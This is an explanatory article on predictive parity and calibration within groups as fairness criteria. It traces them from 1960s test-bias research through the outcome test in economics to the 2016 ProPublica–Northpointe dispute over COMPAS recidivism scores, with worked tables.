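# Predictive parity and calibration within groups: the fairness criterion and the COMPAS recidivism dispute

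## What the criterion says and the terms needed to follow it

Predictive parity and calibration within groups are two statistical tests of whether a prediction is fair to different groups of people. They apply wherever an institution sorts people by a forecast, such as a court predicting new arrests, a bank predicting defaults or a hospital predicting disease. Under both tests, a prediction is fair if the same label or score means the same thing for people from different groups.

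Suppose a court labels some black and some white defendants "higher risk". If 60% of the defendants with that label in each group are arrested again, a judge can interpret the label without considering race. If the figures are 60% for black defendants and 45% for white defendants, the label indicates a lower risk for white defendants, and a judge who treats everyone with the label alike is too harsh on them. Predictive parity requires these percentages to be equal across groups for a yes-or-no label. Calibration applies the same idea to every level of a risk score, which is a number or category that ranks people by how likely an outcome is.

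Exam designers were concerned with this criterion long before machine learning. It became central to the study of algorithmic fairness in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a risk score called COMPAS was biased against black defendants, and the score's maker replied that the score met the criterion.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a web-based assessment of offenders' needs and risk of recidivism. Northpointe first developed it in 1998, and equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* page still offers it as part of the Northpointe Suite software. Criminal justice agencies across the United States use it to inform decisions about placement, supervision and case management. Its general recidivism scale, the one most at issue in 2016, is meant to predict any arrest, for a misdemeanour or a felony, within two years of the assessment,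 according to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*. The software converts a raw score into a decile from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a reference sample of offenders. For the risk scales, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) calls deciles 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A decile of 7 means that a person's raw score is above those of roughly 60% of the norm group, not that the person has a 70% chance of arrest. The guide warns that a low decile for violence need not indicate a low risk if the norm group consists of highly violent offenders. Agencies can choose among eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, so the same decile may correspond to different raw scores for a man and a woman.

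### One hundred people in a two-by-two table

A court scores an invented group of 100 defendants and labels everyone at or above some threshold "higher risk". Over the next two years, 40 recidivate, which in the COMPAS data means they have a new recorded charge or arrest ("a new arrest" for short). This differs from a new offence, since many offences lead to no arrest and some people are arrested without having committed one.

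| | Label: higher risk | Label: lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
| No new arrest | 20 (false positives) | 40 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

"Positive" here refers to the outcome that motivates the prediction, even if that outcome is bad, as in a positive test for a tumour. Five rates can be calculated from the table, each with a different denominator.

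| Rate | Among whom | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | everyone | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | the 50 with the higher-risk label | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | the 50 with the lower-risk label | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | the 60 with no new arrest | 20 / 60 | 33% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | the 40 with a new arrest | 10 / 40 | 25% |

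The false omission rate is the share of people labeled lower-risk who are arrested again. It equals one minus the NPV, or 20% here.

Much of the dispute over COMPAS is about the "among whom" column. The 20 false positives are 40% of the 50 people labeled higher-risk, which is one minus the PPV, and 33% of the 60 people who had no new arrest, which is the FPR. A judge at a hearing knows the label but not yet the outcome, so the 40% figure is the one that bears on how far to trust the label. The 33% figure describes how often people with no new arrest were labeled higher-risk, and nobody can compute it until the two years are over.

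Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, build this difference into their vocabulary. They call the errors among people with a given label "conditional use error", because the label is what officials have when they use the tool, and the errors among people with a given outcome "conditional procedure error". An invented example of theirs shows how the two kinds come apart. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail and 500 succeed, and the algorithm gets 60% of each right. The PPV is 60% and so is the NPV. For the men, Berk and colleagues double the number who fail and change nothing else:

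| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fail on parole, with a prediction of failure | 300 | 600 |
| Fail on parole, with a prediction of success | 200 | 400 |
| Succeed on parole, with a prediction of failure | 200 | 200 |
| Succeed on parole, with a prediction of success | 300 | 300 |
| FPR and FNR | 40% each | 40% each |
| PPV | 60% | 75% |
| NPV | 60% | 43% |

Doubling the number of people who fail doesn't change the error rates by outcome, because the same proportion of them are predicted to fail. But it does change the predictive values, because each is calculated from a group that includes both people who fail and people who succeed. A prediction of failure is now more reliable for men than for women, and a prediction of success is less reliable.

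### The conditions in symbols

In the formal conditions, Y is the outcome, 1 for a new arrest and 0 for none. S is the score, A is the group, and t is the threshold. A person whose score is t or higher gets the higher-risk label. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the probability of a new arrest among members of group a whose score is s.

Predictive parity holds at the threshold t when, for any two groups a and b,

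P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S ≥ t, A = b).

Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same in every group. This definition comes from Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which studies recidivism scores using the COMPAS data. The only difference is in notation. Chouldechova counts only scores strictly above a cutoff, so a cutoff of 4 in that paper is a threshold of 5 here. Predictive parity depends on both the score and the threshold, so a score can have it at one threshold but not at another.

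Predictive parity in Chouldechova's sense requires groups to have equal PPVs, but not equal NPVs. In a second invented group of 100 defendants, the court gives only 20 the higher-risk label, and 12 of the 20 have a new arrest. The PPV is 60%, as in the first group, so predictive parity holds. If 24 of the remaining 80 also have a new arrest, the NPV is 70%, against 80% in the first group, and the lower-risk label is less reassuring in the second group.

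Equal calibration drops the threshold and looks at each score separately. It requires, for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b).

The condition does not depend on the number used to label a score. If 55% of the people at decile 7 in each group have a new arrest, the condition holds at 7, and it would still hold if the software printed a letter instead. Even when the condition holds at every score, the PPVs can differ between the groups, because the people above a threshold can be distributed differently across the scores.

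Calibration within groups is stricter, because there the number counts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, work with scores that are meant as probabilities. Their model sorts people into bins, each with a score between 0 and 1, and requires that in every group the share of people in a bin who have the outcome should equal the bin's score. In the notation above, for every score s and every group a,

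P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

Calibration within groups requires that, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome in each group, not just in the population as a whole. Suppose equal numbers of people from two groups score 0.7, and the outcome occurs in 80% of those from one group and 60% of those from the other. The overall rate is 70%, so the score is calibrated for the population but for neither group. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that this is a matter of fairness as well as accuracy, because when scores do not "mean what they claim to mean" in each group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

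Kleinberg and colleagues also paraphrase the criterion as requiring the outcome to be independent of group once the bin is known. Strictly, this is only equal calibration, because it doesn't require the outcome rate to match the bin's number. The omission would be harmless for a score that runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly accurate. It matters more for COMPAS because a decile is a rank, so equal calibration is the most that anyone can test on the deciles as they stand.

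Still, the distance between the two conditions is short. Suppose 20% of the people at decile 3 and 55% of those at decile 7 have a new arrest, in both groups alike. Replace the 3 by 0.20 and the 7 by 0.55, do the same with the other deciles, and the new score satisfies calibration within groups. In general the replacement for s is

ℓ(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s),

and it works because the rate at s is the same in every group, so that one conversion table serves everybody. Where the groups differ at s, no new number for s fits both of them. The analyst would need a separate conversion table for each group, and would have to know a person's group before reading the score.

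Sufficiency puts the idea in the language of conditional independence:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

A score satisfies sufficiency if, once the score is known, learning the person's group adds nothing to the forecast. With a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same as equal calibration. The definition also applies to labels, where it has two parts. People with the higher-risk label must be rearrested at the same rate in each group (equal PPV), and so must people with the lower-risk label (equal NPV). The two invented groups of defendants meet the first condition but not the second.

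All of these conditions compare outcomes across groups among people who received the same prediction. Error rate balance instead compares predictions among people who had the same outcome, and requires false positive rates and false negative rates to be equal across groups. It conflicts with predictive parity whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

Real data sets don't yield exactly equal rates, so analysts also need a measure of the gap. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021), a set of statistics course notes, uses the difference between the two rates and mentions the ratio as an alternative. US agencies that enforce anti-discrimination law use a ratio. They generally don't pursue a claim of disparate impact unless one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. The choice matters because the ratio, unlike the difference, can change when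 the same results are stated as error rates. In the two invented groups, the NPVs are 80% and 70%, a difference of 10 points and a ratio of 0.88, which is above 0.8. The false omission rates are 20% and 30%, which also differ by 10 points, but their ratio is 0.67, which is below 0.8.

### One idea under many names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of fairness definitions, complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the field. The conditions above go by inconsistent names, sometimes within a single paper. Chouldechova's October 2016 draft of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* calls equal calibration "test fairness", with "well-calibrated" in brackets after it. The idea came from educational and psychological testing, where specialists describe a test that meets the condition as free from predictive bias.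 The February 2017 revision calls the condition "calibration" and defines predictive parity separately. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) also uses "calibration" to mean equal calibration, and applies it to reoffending rates across race groups.

"Group calibration" is more confusing because it currently has two meanings. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define it as independence of outcome and group given the score, which is equal calibration. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, also require each score to equal the outcome rate among the people in each group who receive it, which is calibration within groups. They call the independence condition "sufficiency", following Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label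 Bias*, use "group sufficiency" to mean equal calibration of risk scores.

| Name | Who uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Test fairness | Chouldechova, October 2016 draft | Equal calibration |
| Absence of predictive bias | Psychometrics | Equal calibration |
| Group calibration | Liu and colleagues | Equal calibration |
| Group calibration | Benger and Ligett | Calibration within groups |
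| Calibration within groups | Kleinberg and colleagues | Calibration within groups |
| Sufficiency | Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan | Outcome independent of group, given the score or label |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Berk and colleagues | Equal PPV and equal NPV |
| Predictive parity | Chouldechova, February 2017 | Equal PPV |
| Predictive parity | Benger and Ligett | Equal PPV and equal NPV |

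The last two rows are the most likely to mislead. Berk and colleagues point out that Chouldechova's condition matches their own for the positive class only, and Benger and Ligett note in a footnote that some authors mean equal PPV alone, while they themselves also require equal NPV. The two invented groups of defendants satisfy predictive parity if it means equal PPV alone, but violate it if equal NPV is also required. From here on, "predictive parity" means equal PPV at a given threshold, and any further requirement of equal NPV is stated explicitly.

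## Before 2016: equal prediction as the test of bias in exams, policing and parole

Researchers arrived at the idea of equal prediction more than once. Psychologists studying admission exams and hiring tests defined it in the 1960s, soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by universities that take federal money. Economists developed a closely related idea while studying how to detect prejudice in lenders and police officers. Criminologists later used the psychologists' version to check risk scores for racial bias. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the psychologists' work and finds that several fairness definitions from 1966 to 1976 are identical to ones that computer scientists proposed decades later.

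### Cleary's test of the SAT

In the mid-1960s it was unclear whether the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a college entrance exam, could predict the grades of black students at integrated colleges. Clark and Plotkin had suggested in 1963 that it might not. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service doubted their evidence, partly because the students they followed had attended colleges of very different selectivity, where the same grade could mean different things. In *Test Bias* (1966), she therefore compared black and white students within the same college. Later writers usually cite the 1968 journal version.

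Cleary called a test biased against or in favour of a group if it makes "consistent nonzero errors of prediction" for the group's members. To look for such errors, an analyst fits a regression line, the straight line that best predicts an outcome from a score, and checks whether the same line fits both groups. In its modern form the check uses a single equation:

Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂A + b₃(S × A) + error

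Y is the student's average grade in college, S is the SAT score, and A is 1 for black students and 0 for white students. The line for white students has intercept b₀ and slope b₁, and the line for black students has intercept b₀ + b₂ and slope b₁ + b₃. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, the same line fits both groups and the test is unbiased. If only b₂ differs from zero, the lines are parallel, and the white students' line mispredicts black students' grades by the same amount at every score. If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the error changes with the score, and the white students' line may overpredict grades for some black students and underpredict them for others.

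Suppose white students with an SAT score of 500 average 2.5 in college. If black students with the same score average 2.7, the prediction line for white students underpredicts black students' grades, and a college that relies on it will reject black applicants who would have done better than the white applicants it admits. If black students with that score average 2.3, the line overpredicts their grades, and the error favours black applicants.

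When the outcome Y is yes-or-no, such as a new arrest, its average at a given score is the arrest rate at that score. Passing Cleary's test therefore amounts to equal calibration, provided the fitted curve has the right shape. When the outcome is a grade, the test is weaker than sufficiency because it compares only the average grade at each score, and two groups with the same average can still differ in the spread of their grades.

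The data were hard to collect because many integrated colleges had too few black students for the analysis, and most kept no record of race. At the first college in the study, an eastern state-supported institution with about 5,000 male students, two people independently classified students by race from the photographs in their files, and a third person settled disagreements. Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She then compared the black students' grades with those of two white samples, one random and one matched on curriculum and class.

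At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the southwest, the lines differed, and the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased there in favour of black students. The study is modest evidence that the SAT is unbiased, because the second college had only 148 black students and a real difference between two lines can easily fail to reach significance in so small a sample. Cleary also warned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion.

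Temp repeated the comparison at 13 institutions in *Test Bias* (1971), looking in particular for underprediction of black students' grades. In *Bias in Selection* (1972), Cole reviewed Cleary, Temp and other studies of college admissions and found that underprediction of minority students was "very rare". More often, the two lines were similar or the majority's line lay above the minority's. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted black students' grades.

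### The rival definitions of the 1970s

Cleary's test does not measure how many people from each group a college admits. If one group has lower scores and lower grades on average, a single line may fit both groups perfectly while a single cutoff excludes nearly everyone in the lower-scoring group. Several psychologists thought a definition of fairness should address this.

Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that colleges should select from each group in proportion to the share of the group that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. Nancy Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if admitted should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. For hiring, Robert Guion held in 1966 that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities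 of getting it. Einhorn and Bass turned this into a procedure in 1971, in which the employer hires everyone whose chance of success is above a minimum that is the same for every group.

Cole worked through an invented case to show how far these definitions diverge. A college has 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. The regression line is the same in both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. Half of the majority applicants would succeed, against 31% of the minority applicants, who also score one standard deviation lower on the test. Each definition then implies its own pair of cutoffs:

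| Definition | Cutoff, minority | Cutoff, majority | Minority selected | Majority selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary; Einhorn and Bass | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike | 0.11 | 0.78 | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole | −0.02 | 0.81 | 16.4% | 20.9% |

On Cole's assumptions, the common cutoff gives an applicant who would succeed about a 36% chance of admission in the majority and about a 10% chance in the minority. Among those admitted, about 76% of the majority and 74% of the minority succeed. The cutoff is therefore nearly fair by predictive parity but very unfair by Cole's standard. Cole's own cutoffs give applicants who would succeed a 32% chance of admission in both groups.

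Cole objected to the common rule mainly because of its effect on groups for which the test predicts poorly. In such a group, even a high score raises the predicted grade only slightly, so few members reach the required prediction. In another of Cole's cases, the rule admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them could succeed. Cole thought the institution should bear the consequences of its failure to find a better predictor. The institution lost little in these examples. At worst, the success rate among those admitted fell from 88% under Einhorn and Bass's procedure to 81% under Cole's. Cole conceded that an institution has good reason to seek the applicants most likely to succeed when each place involves a large investment.

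Predictive parity itself appeared in 1973, when Robert Linn described equal success rates among those selected as a possible criterion, without recommending it. Petersen and Novick completed the set in 1976 by adding to Cole's and Linn's conditions their counterparts for people who would fail and people whom the institution rejects. "Positive" in this literature means admission or success, so the signs are reversed compared with COMPAS, but the conditions carry over:

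| Proposal | What must be equal across groups | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Cole | Share selected, among those who would succeed | Equality of opportunity (equal FNR) |
| Linn | Share who succeed, among those selected | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick | Cole's condition, plus the share rejected among those who would fail | Error rate balance |
| Petersen and Novick | Linn's condition, plus the share who would fail among those rejected | Sufficiency, for a label |
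| Thorndike | Number selected divided by number who would succeed | None in common use |

Richard Darlington had already shown algebraically in 1971 that such definitions conflict. He restated them as conditions on the correlations between group and score, r(A,S), between group and outcome, r(A,Y), and between score and outcome, r(S,Y). The restatement is exact when the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

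- Cleary's definition becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y) / r(S,Y).
- Thorndike's becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y).
- A further definition, r(A,S) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y), holds when group has no bearing on the score once the outcome is known. Cole's procedure satisfies it.
- The simplest, r(A,S) = 0, allows no correlation between group and score.

If the correlation between group and outcome, r(A,Y), is 0.2, as in Darlington's graph, and the correlation between test score and outcome, r(S,Y), is 0.5, then the correlation between group and score must be 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under the third and 0 under the last. No such test can meet two of these conditions at once. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if r(A,Y) / r(S,Y) equals r(A,Y), which requires either that group and outcome are uncorrelated (r(A,Y) = 0) or that the test predicts perfectly (r(S,Y) = 1). The impossibility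 proofs of 2016 and 2017 have the same two exceptions.

The formulas also show that, oddly, the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores must correlate with group to meet Cleary's definition. At r(S,Y) = 0.25 the required correlation is 0.8, and below 0.2 no test can qualify, because the correlation would have to exceed 1. Group membership helps to predict the outcome, and an unbiased score must contain all of that information, which a weak score can do only if it correlates strongly with group. Darlington noted that Thorndike's definition falls midway between the first and the third, but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

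Psychometricians returned to the conflict in 2008. *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* considers a test that measures a trait in the same way in two groups with different averages. At a common cutoff, the test generally identifies a larger share of the people who truly qualify in the group with the higher average, and a larger share of the people who truly do not in the other group. A risk score that works identically in both groups will therefore generally have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher average risk.

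The debate of the 1970s ended without agreement on a definition of fairness. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to it in March 1976, and Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have halted afterward. By then several participants had concluded that choosing between definitions meant choosing between values. Darlington wanted institutions to state openly how much extra weight they give to selecting members of a disadvantaged group, and Petersen and Novick wanted to replace group parity with a calculation of expected social benefit. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, pointed out that an institution can use a biased test fairly or an unbiased test unfairly, a distinction that outlasted the debate. Cleary's definition describes the test, whereas Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's describe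 what an institution does with it.

Thorndike also pointed out that the whole discussion rests on the assumption that the outcome measure is itself relevant, reliable and unbiased. A regression of grades on scores can't show whether the professors graded fairly, and a regression of arrests on risk scores likewise can't show whether the police made arrests fairly.

### The outcome test in economics

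Economists wanted to detect prejudice in the person making the decision. Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats prejudice as a taste that people will pay to indulge. A prejudiced lender, for example, turns down profitable loans to people in a group it dislikes. If a bank holds black applicants to a stricter credit standard than white applicants, the black applicants it accepts should default less often. In the 1990s Becker therefore argued that people who suspect banks of discrimination should look at default rates among borrowers, not just rejection rates among applicants. This comparison of results among the people selected became known as the outcome test.

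John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd applied the test to the police in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (2001), using records of 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. The police searched black drivers far out of proportion to their share of the traffic. Officers might have been prejudiced, or they might only have been trying to find as much contraband as possible and had reason to expect more of it in black drivers' cars.

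To separate the two explanations, Knowles and colleagues modelled the behaviour of officers and drivers. An officer searches a car if the chance of finding something is high enough to justify the search. If searches of one group succeed more often, officers search that group more, and its members respond by carrying contraband less often. Without prejudice, this continues until searches of every group succeed equally often. An officer prejudiced against black drivers will search them on a lower chance of finding something, so a lower success rate for black drivers would be a sign of prejudice. In Maryland, the rates were 34% for black drivers and 32% for white drivers, which the three economists read as consistent with no prejudice against black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which did suggest prejudice by the same reasoning.

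If a search counts as a positive label, the success rate of searches is the PPV, and the outcome test is predictive parity applied to human decisions. Inferring from equal success rates that officers are not prejudiced depends on the economists' model, because the average success rate does not generally reveal the standard officers apply to borderline cases. A separate complaint, even when success rates are equal, is that police were more likely to search an innocent black driver than an innocent white one, since they searched black drivers much more often and about two-thirds of those searches found nothing. An innocent driver who is searched is a false positive, so this is a gap in false positive rates.

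### Risk scores for prisoners and probationers

Cleary's definition reached criminal justice through the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly. Camilli's *Test fairness* (2006) reproduces the fairness standards from the 1999 edition. Under Standard 7.6, researchers who study whether a test predicts differently for different groups should either fit a separate regression for each group or enter group as a moderator variable (the interaction term in the equation above). Camilli also explains that unequal average scores alone do not show bias. A stopwatch that accurately shows one group of runners to be faster than another isn't biased. Under the standards, testers should still investigate such gaps when a test affects people's life chances.

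In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp applied this approach to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people after release. They studied 34,794 black and white federal offenders, with later arrest as the outcome. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), a later article by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, describes the two parts of the framework. The first compares how strongly scores predict arrest for each race, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. The second adapts Cleary's test to a yes-or-no outcome, using logistic regression to predict the probability of arrest and checking whether the intercept or slope differs by race.

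Skeem and Lowenkamp found little evidence of bias by these standards. The PCRA predicted arrest strongly for both races, and a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of arrest for black and white offenders. Black offenders scored higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation, and criminal history accounted for roughly two-thirds of that gap. Skeem and Lowenkamp treated the gap as a possible source of disparate impact, meaning that some uses of the score could harm black offenders more, and distinguished this from bias in the instrument. The large number of offenders makes the finding much firmer than Cleary's, but it concerns arrests. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, a score can match arrest rates in both groups and still overstate how often black people offend.

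A smaller line of research looked at errors instead. Whiteacre (2006), in *Testing the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) for Racial/Ethnic Bias*, used contingency tables, like the two-by-two table of 100 defendants above, to examine a widely used commercial risk score at a federal community corrections centre. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the study covered 532 men on work release and found that the score wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of Caucasians and 25% of Hispanics. These figures describe one way of using the score, because the types and rates of error depended on the cutoff and on which measure of performance the score was supposed to predict. Whiteacre urged correctional agencies to draw up such tables, and ProPublica followed the method in its analysis of COMPAS.

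Other studies had mixed results. *The LSI-R and the Compas* followed 975 men released from New Jersey prisons between 1999 and 2002 and found that the validity of both scores was inconsistent across racial and ethnic groups. *Psychometric Racial and Ethnic Predictive Inequities* (2015), a study of probationers, found that the instrument was more likely to rate black probationers too low and white probationers too high, the opposite of Whiteacre's finding. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk instruments in 2013, and Desmarais told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of American studies on whether the scores were racially biased.

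In early 2016, a risk-assessment researcher who followed the testing standards would have called a score racially unbiased if black and white people with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate, and if the score ranked people about equally well within each race. A higher average score for black people would not have counted as bias if their arrest rate was higher too. Flores and colleagues wrote that it was "not true at all" that a difference in average scores amounts to test bias. Unequal false positive rates were not an established part of this definition, although Whiteacre had treated them as evidence of bias ten years earlier.

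## May to October 2016: ProPublica, Northpointe and the Broward County scores

On 23 May 2016, ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016), in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida, because it wrongly flagged them as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe replied in July that black and white defendants with the same label were rearrested at similar rates. Both sides used the same records and hardly disagreed about the numbers.

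Broward's sheriff adopted COMPAS in 2008, hoping to relieve an overcrowded jail without building another. Since then, the county has scored nearly everyone soon after arrest, and judges see the scores when they decide on pretrial release. Northpointe derives the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records.

It is unclear how much high scores harmed defendants in Broward. The judge who handled most release hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years, and higher scores were only slightly correlated with longer detention before trial. The effect was clear for one man in Wisconsin, Paul Zilly, who had agreed to a plea deal for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor recommended a year in county jail, but after seeing Zilly's scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two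 years in state prison. The judge later cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

### How ProPublica gathered the data

Through a public records request, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the tool at that stage. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found that 3.75% had been matched incorrectly.

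ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if, within two years, they were charged with an offence committed after the one that led to the assessment. Traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. For its comparison of errors, ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white. Later research found a mistake in this filtering step.

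ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", combining Northpointe's medium and high categories. It took this threshold from the company's guide, which says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones.

### One table, two sets of rates

The results for black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black, higher risk | Black, lower risk | White, higher risk | White, lower risk |
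|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |
| Total | 2,174 | 1,522 | 854 | 1,600 |

These eight counts yield both sides' figures:

| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 805 / 1,795 = 45% | 349 / 1,488 = 23% |
| FNR | 532 / 1,901 = 28% | 461 / 966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63% | 505 / 854 = 59% |
| NPV | 990 / 1,522 = 65% | 1,139 / 1,600 = 71% |
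| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51% | 966 / 2,454 = 39% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely to have been labeled lower-risk. Northpointe based its defence on the positive and negative predictive values, which differed between the two groups by only 4 and 6 percentage points. ProPublica had already published these figures in May, noting that black defendants with higher scores "did recidivate slightly more often" than white ones.

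The separate COMPAS score for violent crime showed the same pattern but was a much weaker predictor. Only 20% of the people it flagged were later arrested for a violent offence. The false positive rate was 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the positive predictive value was 21% and 17%, respectively.

ProPublica also asked whether age, gender or criminal history could explain the racial difference in scores. It used logistic regression to predict whether a defendant would score 5 or more, based on race, age, gender, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the current charge, and whether the person had a new arrest in the next two years. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to score 5 or more.

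This regression partly repeats the first finding. It controls for the later outcome, so, like the FPR and FNR, it compares black and white defendants who had the same outcome. It therefore shows that the gap in error rates remains after adjustment for a few characteristics. It can't show that COMPAS overstates black defendants' chance of arrest, because that would require comparing the outcomes of black and white defendants with the same score.

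### Northpointe's case for predictive values

Northpointe answered on 8 July with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a 37-page technical report by William Dieterich and colleagues. The company also posted a summary, *Response to ProPublica*, in which it "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. The report relied on two standards, which Northpointe called accuracy equity and predictive parity.

A score has accuracy equity if it works equally well in each group at distinguishing people who will have a new arrest from people who won't. Northpointe measured this by the AUC, which was about 0.69 for both races. ProPublica had also found little difference between the races when it analyzed the time to a new arrest. COMPAS correctly ranked 62.5% of pairs of white defendants and 62.3% of pairs of black defendants.

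Accuracy equity is a weak guarantee of fairness, however. Suppose Northpointe added the same amount to every black defendant's raw score. The ranking and AUC within each race would stay the same, but black defendants would now look riskier than white defendants with the same chance of arrest.

A test of predictive parity would detect such a change. Northpointe considered a score to have predictive parity if its predictive values were similar across groups, and it compared both positive and negative predictive values. It also broke down its results by decile to show that the finding did not depend on one threshold.

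The main argument for this standard is that an official such as a judge knows a defendant's label when making a decision, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The official can therefore apply the PPV to the case but not the FPR. Northpointe called the FPR and FNR "model errors", and called one minus the PPV and one minus the NPV "target population errors". *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton 2019) quotes Northpointe's report as saying that model errors are "of no practical use to a practitioner" assessing someone's chance of reoffending.

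Northpointe also attributed the gap in error rates to a difference in base rates, which it accused ProPublica of ignoring. Black defendants in Broward had a higher rate of new arrests, so an accurate score would put more of them above any given threshold, including more who would not be arrested again. The company called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently.

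This explanation is sound, but it doesn't make the FPR irrelevant. A practitioner needs the PPV to interpret a label, while a county deciding whether to buy the software may well want to know whom its mistakes will affect. The county can find that out from past cases. Hamilton adds that Northpointe did not apply its objection consistently. The AUC is calculated from true and false positive rates, so it too depends on outcomes that a practitioner doesn't yet know. In its 2017 practitioners' guide, the company also cited similar error rates across groups in a California county as evidence of fairness.

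### The meaning of ProPublica's row labels

Northpointe also made a narrower charge, that ProPublica had presented model errors as if they were target population errors. The table in ProPublica's *Machine Bias* had a row called "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for African Americans. A reader could easily take this to mean that 44.9% of the black defendants labeled higher risk did not reoffend. The true figure is 37%, which is lower than the figure for white defendants.

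The row label fits at least three quantities:

| Share labeled higher-risk with no new arrest | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Among those with no new arrest (the FPR, which ProPublica reported) | 45% | 23% |
| Among those labeled higher-risk (one minus the PPV) | 37% | 41% |
| Among all defendants | 22% | 14% |

The second row of ProPublica's table, "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend", has the same problem. It gives the false negative rate, which is 48% for white defendants and 28% for black defendants. Among people labeled lower risk, 29% of white defendants and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, so the gap again reverses.

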